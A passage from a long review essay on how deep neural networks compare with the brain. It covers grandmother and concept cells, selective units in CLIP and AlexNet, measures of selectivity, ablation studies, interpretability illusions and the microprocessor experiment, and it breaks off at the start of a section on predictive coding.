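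This is a reasonable defence of a research programme about the brain, but it gives less support to a claim about the inside of a particular network. If ResNet-50 relies on texture where people rely on shape, the possibility of building a better network doesn't make ResNet-50's layers any more like the cortex.

Networks have come to behave more like people, but their encoding scores have not kept pace. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's reliance on shape from 22% to 81% by training it on images with scrambled textures, and by 2023 a very large Google model had reached 87%. But Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks had begun to predict IT less well as they became more accurate at recognising objects. In 2025, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf compared several hundred models and found that larger models and more data kept improving the match with human behaviour, while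 the match with neural recordings levelled off.

Different mechanisms can also produce similar behaviour. People readily join separate fragments of line into one outline, and researchers had long assumed that this requires recurrence, meaning signals that loop back through the system. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* reports that AlexNet, in which signals only run forward, can in principle do the same. The researchers don't conclude that the brain does this without recurrence, and the result would be poor evidence for that, since it shows what a forward-only network can do, not how the brain works.

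*Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* finds that models built by hand can match V1 better than deep networks do, even though the networks' edge filters ought to make V1 the easiest area for them to match. The study used brain scans of eight people looking at 515 images, and judged every network by its best-fitting layer. The traditional models in the comparison included HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio had based in 1999 on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Since models that are far worse at recognising objects can match V1 better, a good match to V1 does not by itself show that training has made a network see as we do.

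## Grandmother cells: does one unit stand for one thing? 1969 to 2021

The top of Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy might hold a cell for one particular person. Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his MIT students a story about such cells, which *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) reprints. In the story, a Russian surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

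The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed much the same idea. In 1967 he extended Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy upwards and predicted "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, places and other familiar things. A few years later Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces. But even the most selective face neurons usually responded to a variety of other faces too, though more weakly, so it seemed more likely that a group of neurons codes for each face together.

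In 1972, Horace Barlow took a position between the two in a paper that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He thought that few neurons are active at the upper levels of the hierarchy and that the activity of each carries a lot of information. But he rejected grandmother cells because he didn't think one cell could represent every aspect of what a person sees. He proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells instead. The name was a joke about the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness.

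"Grandmother cell" never acquired a fixed meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that people used it both for a cell that responds to one's own grandmother and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general, and that nobody had settled whether it should respond to her voice or perfume as well as her face. The usual definition requires each cell to respond to only one thing but allows many cells to respond to the same thing, as in Lettvin's story, where the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells.

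### Three ways to represent 28 people

Suppose a brain or a network has to tell 28 people apart using cells that are either on or off. With grandmother cells, it needs at least 28, one for each person. A sparse code could use eight cells and turn on a different pair for each person, since eight cells form exactly 28 pairs. Each cell is in seven pairs, so it responds to seven people. A distributed code needs only five cells, because five cells have 32 on-off combinations. These can be chosen so that each cell is on for 14 of the 28 people.

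Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, express the difference between such codes as the fraction of all things that a cell responds to. In this example, the fraction is 1/28 for the grandmother cells, 1/4 for the sparse code and 1/2 for the distributed code. Someone who saw a single cell turn on could name the person if it were a grandmother cell, but would have seven candidates with the sparse code and 14 with the distributed code.

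### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The best-known candidates for grandmother cells come from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight patients to find where their seizures began, and *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from those electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, and in a later session showed three to eight different pictures of whatever had produced a response.

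One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself but did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A third recording showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in a patient who thought both were the Opera House, so the response followed what the patient believed the picture showed. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could tell from such firing which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture.

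These cases were a small minority. Quian Quiroga and colleagues isolated 993 signals, each from one neuron or a few they couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or objects.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that code for one thing only. They noted that some of the neurons had two preferences, and that nobody can show many pictures in half an hour. They also argued that if a neuron responded to only one thing in the world, they would have been very lucky to find that thing so quickly.

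A rough calculation shows that a neuron that responds to 100 things will usually look as if it responds to only one. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things that a person can recognise, or 0.5%. If a researcher shows the person 100 different things and the neuron responds to one of them, the chance that it responds to none of the other 99 is 0.995⁹⁹, or about 61%. The chance would have been higher in the real sessions, which covered fewer than 100 different things because many of the pictures were repeated views of the same 14 or so people and objects.

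Using 1,425 recorded signals, Waydo and colleagues estimated more carefully that a neuron in this region responds on average to about 0.54% of things. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, that comes to about 50 to 150 things per neuron. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) cites this as 50 to 150 other images that would drive the Aniston neuron. But the estimate is of things rather than images, and it is an average over neurons rather than a measurement of that one. Waydo and colleagues also regard it as an upper bound, partly because most neurons near an electrode stay silent and so go unnoticed.

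Many researchers now call these neurons "concept cells". When one responds to several things, those things tend to be related. For example, the day after the first recording, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

A neuron may be highly selective without contributing to recognition. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, compare such neurons to an indicator light that shows what a machine is about to do but controls nothing. They cite recordings from 219 neurons in a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. A classifier given these recordings identified the picture's category 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference, while leaving out 49 neurons with broader tuning made the classifier much worse. This evidence is indirect, since the monkey's brain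 may not use its neurons as the classifier did.

### Units for faces, lamps and sentiment

Both problems, the small number of pictures and the doubt about what a selective neuron contributes, are easier to deal with in an artificial network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) cited the grandmother cell as their inspiration and asked whether a network could learn a unit for faces without being told which pictures contained them. They trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The training goal was much like that of sparse coding.

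Le and colleagues then tested each unit as a face detector on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 were faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the best. The most accurate unit was right 81.7% of the time. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When they removed the frames with detectable faces and trained the network again, the best unit scored 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original unit had learned from faces. The network also developed units sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. But the face unit was far from a grandmother cell, since it responded to faces in general and got almost one picture in five wrong.

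Other researchers looked for object units in networks trained with labels. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms, had developed units for objects in them, such as lamps. Two years later David Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the search with a method called Network Dissection, which Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. It uses 60,000 images in which more than a thousand concepts are marked pixel by pixel. The method measures the overlap between the area where a unit is active and the area that a concept occupies, then divides it by the total area that the two cover. If the result is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. This standard is lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 of them (8/192 is about 0.042).

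A better candidate turned up in a language model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte in a collection of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read text one byte at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. One of these units tracked whether a review was favourable. A single threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%.

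Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network was writing. When they held it at 1, the network produced favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, it produced mostly unfavourable ones, though some of these still contained praise. So the unit affects what the network writes, as well as tracking its sentiment. Sentiment may be an unusually easy case, because it is a single quantity that runs from bad to good and helps to predict much of the text in a product review.

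### The multimodal units in CLIP

The closest match to the human recordings came from CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a unit in the image network that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the written word "spider". For comparison, they showed a unit in InceptionV1 that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

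The CLIP units responded to other things too. The Spider-Man unit responded to ordinary spiders, a Barack Obama unit to Michelle Obama, a "morning" unit to breakfast and a Hitler unit to German food. Goh and colleagues studied a Donald Trump unit in more detail and labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to politicians who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, and its activation fell well below zero for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr.

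These associations can make the model misclassify images. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". By activating this unit, the researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank.

Because of the associations, Goh and colleagues thought "grandmother neuron" was the wrong name and compared the units to topics instead. They also checked a sample of 50 units from the same layer. They could interpret 76%, while 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and they could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

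CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise, and Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found one in every version of the model. They also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often identify photographs taken there. OpenAI suspected that the information was present as a direction or in some more complex form. Much of the field then studied directions, until some researchers returned to single units in 2026.

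The comparison with the brain describes CLIP's units fairly well, although they resemble concept cells more than grandmother cells. Like concept cells, they respond to photographs, drawings and written names, as well as to related things. There is less reason to think that the units and the cells arise in the same way or do the same job. Captions connect pictures of Spider-Man with the word "spider", so training a network to match pictures with captions favors treating the pictures and the word alike, whether or not any brain does so. The human neurons also probably serve memory more than recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally.

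### How selective is a selective unit?

Researchers have measured selectivity in several ways, and these can give very different results for the same unit. Take an invented unit and 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show monarch butterflies:

| Activation | Monarch photographs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 495 |
| 0 | 40 | 9,405 |

Precision is the share of the most strongly activating images that belong to one class. Zhou and colleagues looked at the top 60 images for each unit and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. The top ten images for the invented unit are all monarchs, so its precision on those ten is 1.0.

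Ari Morcos and colleagues used class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, in 2018. It compares the unit's average activation for the class, μ_A, with its average for everything else, μ_other:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

The invented unit's average activation is (10 × 10 + 50 × 4)/100 = 3 for monarchs and (495 × 4)/9,900 = 0.2 for the other photographs. Its CCMAS is therefore 2.8/3.2, or about 0.88, which also looks high.

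Signal-detection measures treat the unit as an alarm that goes off above some threshold. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other photographs above it. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. If the threshold lies between 0 and 4, the invented unit has a hit rate of 0.60, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and an informedness of 0.55. A threshold between 4 and 10 eliminates false alarms but lowers both the hit rate and informedness to 0.10, so the unit's maximum informedness is 0.55. Yet at the threshold that gives this maximum, 495 of the 555 photographs that set off the alarm, or 89%, don't show monarchs.

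All of these results are correct. Precision covers only the strongest responses, and CCMAS compares averages but does not account for how much the two groups overlap. But someone who called this unit a monarch detector because of its precision would probably be surprised that it misses 40% of monarchs and responds mostly to other things.

Gale and colleagues found real units like this in AlexNet. They recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers, using 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a CCMAS above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. None of the three layers had a grandmother unit, meaning one that responds more to every member of a class than to anything else. The closest was a unit with a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies, but only 8% of the monarch photographs activated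 it more than all the other photographs did.

They examined another monarch unit more closely. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, but 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs didn't activate it at all. They also reported that over 99% of the photographs that activated the unit above its best threshold showed something else. That figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because fewer than one in 500 photographs in the collection showed a monarch. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and to only 2% of everything else, about 92% of the photographs it responded to would not show a monarch. The unit they examined had a maximum informedness of 0.82, which implies a false-alarm rate of at most 18% in the sense defined above.

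Gale and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated each unit and asked paid volunteers whether they saw a common object in them. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested. The images were therefore poor evidence for object detectors in the hidden layers.

The researchers looked at a few units that Network Dissection had rated highly in two later image networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They plotted the three with the best scores for buses. None reached Zhou's precision threshold of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero. The researchers concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

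For AlexNet this is convincing, provided that "object" means one of the categories the network was trained to recognize. The evidence from the other two networks is much weaker because it covers few units. Each photograph also has only one label, so a unit that correctly responds to a bus in the background of a street scene may be counted as a false alarm. A unit may also detect something narrower or broader than a category. Gale and colleagues suggest that their monarch unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. If so, the unit could be an excellent detector of that feature.

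The 90% figure for CLIP's Trump unit is its precision at high activations, so it does not show how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the unit strongly. The sentiment unit distinguishes favourable from unfavourable reviews well. Its accuracy was 92.3% on a test set with equal numbers of each, which corresponds to an informedness of about 0.85. Morcos and others tested a separate question, whether a network needs its most selective units, by ablating them.

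### Why short-term memory might need dedicated units

Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist behind the 2022 critique of vision models, worked on both of Gale's studies, but he thinks some networks do learn grandmother cells. In 2014 and 2016 he and his colleagues reported them in small recurrent networks built to model human short-term memory. Many units were perfectly selective. One responded more to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it. Such units appeared when the researchers trained a network to recall a series of words, but not when they trained it on one letter or word at a time.

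Bowers's explanation is that short-term memory has to keep several things active at once. In the eight-cell code for 28 people, suppose cells A and B together stand for your grandmother, and C and D for your doctor. To remember both, the network turns on all four cells. But the same four cells would also be on for the people coded as AC and BD, or as AD and BC, so the pattern doesn't show which two people are being remembered. Using a dedicated cell for each person avoids this ambiguity. Psychologists call the problem the superposition catastrophe. It concerns patterns that are active at the same moment, whereas the superposition hypothesis about networks concerns how many concepts a network can store.

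This would explain why AlexNet, which only has to identify one picture at a time, has no grandmother units. But the memory networks were also far smaller, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that size may account for the difference.

Their 2018 experiments suggest another explanation. Gale and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks to sort patterns of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. The task didn't require memory, yet typically up to 10% of the hidden units were perfectly selective for a class. This was partly due to the design of the patterns, because all the members of a class shared a block of ones, which gave the network an easy shortcut. When the researchers randomly changed about 40% of that block to zeros, the selective units disappeared.

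The researchers also tried dropout, a training method that temporarily switches off a random share of the hidden units. The average number of selective units rose from 18 without dropout to 74 when they switched off 90%, perhaps because spare copies of a dedicated unit protect against this kind of noise. Very few selective units appeared when the output layer already had one unit for each class. AlexNet has such an output layer, so the lack of grandmother units in its hidden layers may be due as much to its output layer as to the absence of any demand on memory.

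Larger recurrent networks, such as the one with the sentiment unit, would be a better test of Bowers's idea. In 2019 Yair Lakretz and colleagues used the term "grandmother cell" for units they had found in another recurrent language model. As of 2020, Gale and colleagues had not yet applied their signal-detection measures to either network.

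## Lesions and tuning curves: neuroscience's methods tried on known systems, 2017 to 2026

Neuroscientists have long recorded what a brain cell responds to, plotted the result as a tuning curve, and studied damaged brains to see which abilities disappear. Researchers who study artificial neural networks adopted both methods, along with the assumption that they reveal what a part does. That assumption is hard to check in a brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

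### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The team's simulation was accurate enough to run old video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could compare their results with the textbook account, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers.

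Jonas and Kording began by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Among the few hundred that remained, some stopped only one game. Each of these belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that one game happened to need and another did not. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

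For the tuning curves, they counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But none of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting it, and the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

The other analyses also returned results that looked like findings about brains:

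| Analysis | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Very weak correlations, as if transistors were independent | Assuming independence fails badly for many transistors at once |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
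| Granger causality (does one region's past help predict another's future?) | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

Many of these results are correct but limited. Together they didn't provide the textbook account, and without that account it would have been hard to tell which results were true.

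The processor experiment is limited as a warning about neural networks. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, and they caution against generalising from a processor to a brain. A transistor has three terminals and a role fixed by its designer, while a unit in a trained network may add up thousands of inputs using learned weights. For this reason, Lindsay considers artificial networks better systems for testing neuroscience's tools.

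### Does a network need its most selective units?

If tuning reveals function, removing a highly selective unit should do more harm than removing an unselective one. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three image networks. The researchers scored each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most, using the CCMAS measure. They then held each unit at zero in turn and recorded how much the network's loss rose on new images.

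In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network. But they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a unit that detects wheels would score poorly if many classes contain wheels, however useful it was.

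Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the result but objected to how Morcos and colleagues had measured harm. They worked with a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Such damage barely changes an average over 365 classes, since a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

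For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance, so as a control Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random and removed the resulting directions instead of units. The damage was then less concentrated in particular classes. They also found that removing more selective units tended to do more harm to the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship between selectivity and overall performance and had not found one.

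This reply is convincing, because someone who says that a unit helps the network recognise beds is making a claim about beds, and overall accuracy tests that claim poorly. But *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none, and that several units could carry the same feature, so units don't correspond one-to-one with classes.

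Such duplication is one reason why Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, gave up on ablating single units. Ablation also can't settle whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

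A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. The main results for ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, were:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 did increasing harm to accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was down to about 25%. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

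The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to directions across many units instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that these had become less selective too.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because an ordinary network may rely on its bed unit even if a differently trained network could recognise bedrooms without one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That goes too far if the aim is to understand a particular network that has such units. Selectivity may also help a network to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important during the first passes through the training data.

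The evidence from language networks is mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, one group found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Another group ablated the sentiment unit from the Amazon review network, and the results were equivocal.

### Successful interventions in the wrong place

Many researchers have turned from ablation to patching, and from single units to directions. To patch a direction, they replace only the part of an activation that lies along it. Behaviour can then change as expected even if the network does not store the relevant information in that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network small enough to work through by hand.

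The network takes in a number x, has three hidden units, and outputs the same number:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit affects the output. The first unit also contains x, but its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing later in the network can use it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

For an input of 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1). For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, so patching correctly identifies h₃ as the unit that carries the number.

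Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂. This replaces the sum of the two activations with its value from the run with input 5 (5 + 0 = 5) but keeps their difference from the run with input 1 (1 − 0 = 1), so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The patched activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes anything when the network runs normally. It uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that h₂ never takes. Patching either one alone would have no effect.

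Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone, where the model should supply the name "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. They used gradient descent to search that MLP for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching the direction they found closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly widened the gap.

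The layer's 3,072 units write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the units have no effect on the output, like h₁ in the toy network. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of their direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They then ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, where they expected the model to carry the information. That direction's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, still enough on average to reverse the model's preference. So the search method can find the right place, but researchers need an additional experiment to tell when it has.

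Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations people would consider good. They attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some force for the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. It has less force for GPT-2, because patching one part of the MLP had a large effect but patching the whole MLP did not.

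A related problem affects attempts to edit facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce. To locate a fact, they added noise to the words that named its subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" cut the probability of the right city, Seattle, from 0.923 to 0.001. The fact seemed to be stored in the layers where restoring the activations raised the probability again.

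If this method finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. In layer 6, the correlation between the share of the probability restored and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation result raised this only to 94.8%. The range of outcomes was admittedly narrow, since edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last. But success across so many layers is also a reason to doubt that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can open a dormant pathway, as their patch did, whether or not the fact was stored there.

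### Simplified pictures that fail on new data

Researchers also simplify networks to understand them, much as Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to six components. They often keep only the few directions along which activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original.

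Friedman and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict which closing bracket came next, which meant finding the most recent bracket still open. Its attention layers do this by comparing vectors called keys and queries. When the researchers reduced these vectors to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

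A different simplification had the opposite effect. When the researchers let the model attend only to the position with the highest score, it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so anyone who had studied only that version would have overestimated the original. The researchers found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of how keeping only the largest components of a network's activations can lose information. The network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two largest components, it could still identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance with fewer than four. A component's size is therefore a poor guide to whether the task requires it.

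### How many experiments, and how many explanations?

Better controls can catch many of these errors, but there may be too many possible experiments to run. When units can substitute for one another, a behaviour may stop only if a particular combination of them is silenced. Ten units have 1,024 possible combinations, and 50 have about 10¹⁵.

*An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* proves that, whatever method researchers use, the most complete kinds of understanding require, in general, a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, unless a widely held hypothesis about computation is false. This is a worst-case result, so trained networks may be easier to understand, or researchers may be able to learn enough from less complete explanations. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an encouraging example, since researchers worked out their mechanism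 by reading the weights, without testing every combination of units.

Even someone who could run every experiment on a network might be left with several explanations of how it works. For example, a network could compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, in two ways. It could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either. The outputs are identical, so someone could tell the two algorithms apart only by examining the network's insides.

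Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that examining a network's insides may not identify a single explanation of how it works. They trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed tests in which the researchers intervened on the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Larger networks may not be ambiguous to the same degree, but nobody can list all the candidates for a large network to find out.

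*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this ambiguity as a deeper problem than the statistical error in the original dead salmon study, which a standard correction would have removed. A classifier trained on activations need only predict well, and many explanations may predict equally well. Interventions narrow the choice, but a network may have several routes that can each produce the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two can be equally simple.

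The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. It also lists less demanding controls than a fully untrained network, such as shuffling the labels or rotating one layer's activations at random, as Zhou and colleagues had done in 2018. If the result from the trained network is stronger than those from 20 randomised ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. Passing the test would show that training produced the effect, though several explanations might remain.

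### Networks as a test bench

Lindsay proposed in 2022 that neuroscientists should systematically test their tools on artificial networks and record the failures as well as the successes. Published studies give a skewed impression of how well a method works, because few people report analyses that failed. Lindsay counts the work on selective units as an early success for this approach, because it challenged an assumption neuroscientists had held for decades.

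Jonas and Kording wanted to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing, because a researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. Lindsay's approach instead judges a method by whether later experiments confirm what it suggested. Researchers can spot a false result immediately in a known system, but a trained network is a better test of whether a method can discover something unexpected.

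Some results favour the borrowed tools. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) emphasises that ablation can distinguish networks that have learned a general rule from those that have memorised their examples. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks with different settings and removed more and more units from each. Networks that withstood the damage better also tended to be more accurate on new images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. Lesions therefore indicated how well a whole network generalised, even though a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the harm from removing it.

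In 2026 the debate reached a wider audience of neuroscientists through The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay that introduced a discussion among eight experts. Its author observes that neuroscientists increasingly aim for prediction, while machine-learning researchers have taken up causal explanation and the tools of neuroscience. The author is pessimistic about both trends, citing the localisation errors, the misleading simplifications and the exponential number of experiments, and adding that even approximate understanding of a circuit can be intractable. The author thinks neuroscientists have given these results too little attention and keep using the same tools largely because they lack better ones.

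The essay also uses the drug L-DOPA to illustrate what a causal explanation should achieve. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that the symptoms will improve, but treating the headaches with a painkiller would not change the improvement. A causal explanation must still predict correctly after such an intervention. Makelov and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 when they removed the disconnected part of each direction and learned which of their two successful patches to trust.

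## Predictive coding, 1999 to 2026

In Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, signals run upwards from edges to shapes to objects. The cortex also has many connections that run back down, and in 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a purpose for them. In their theory, each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it and sends the prediction down. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends up only the difference, called the prediction error. The higher area uses the error to correct its estimate.

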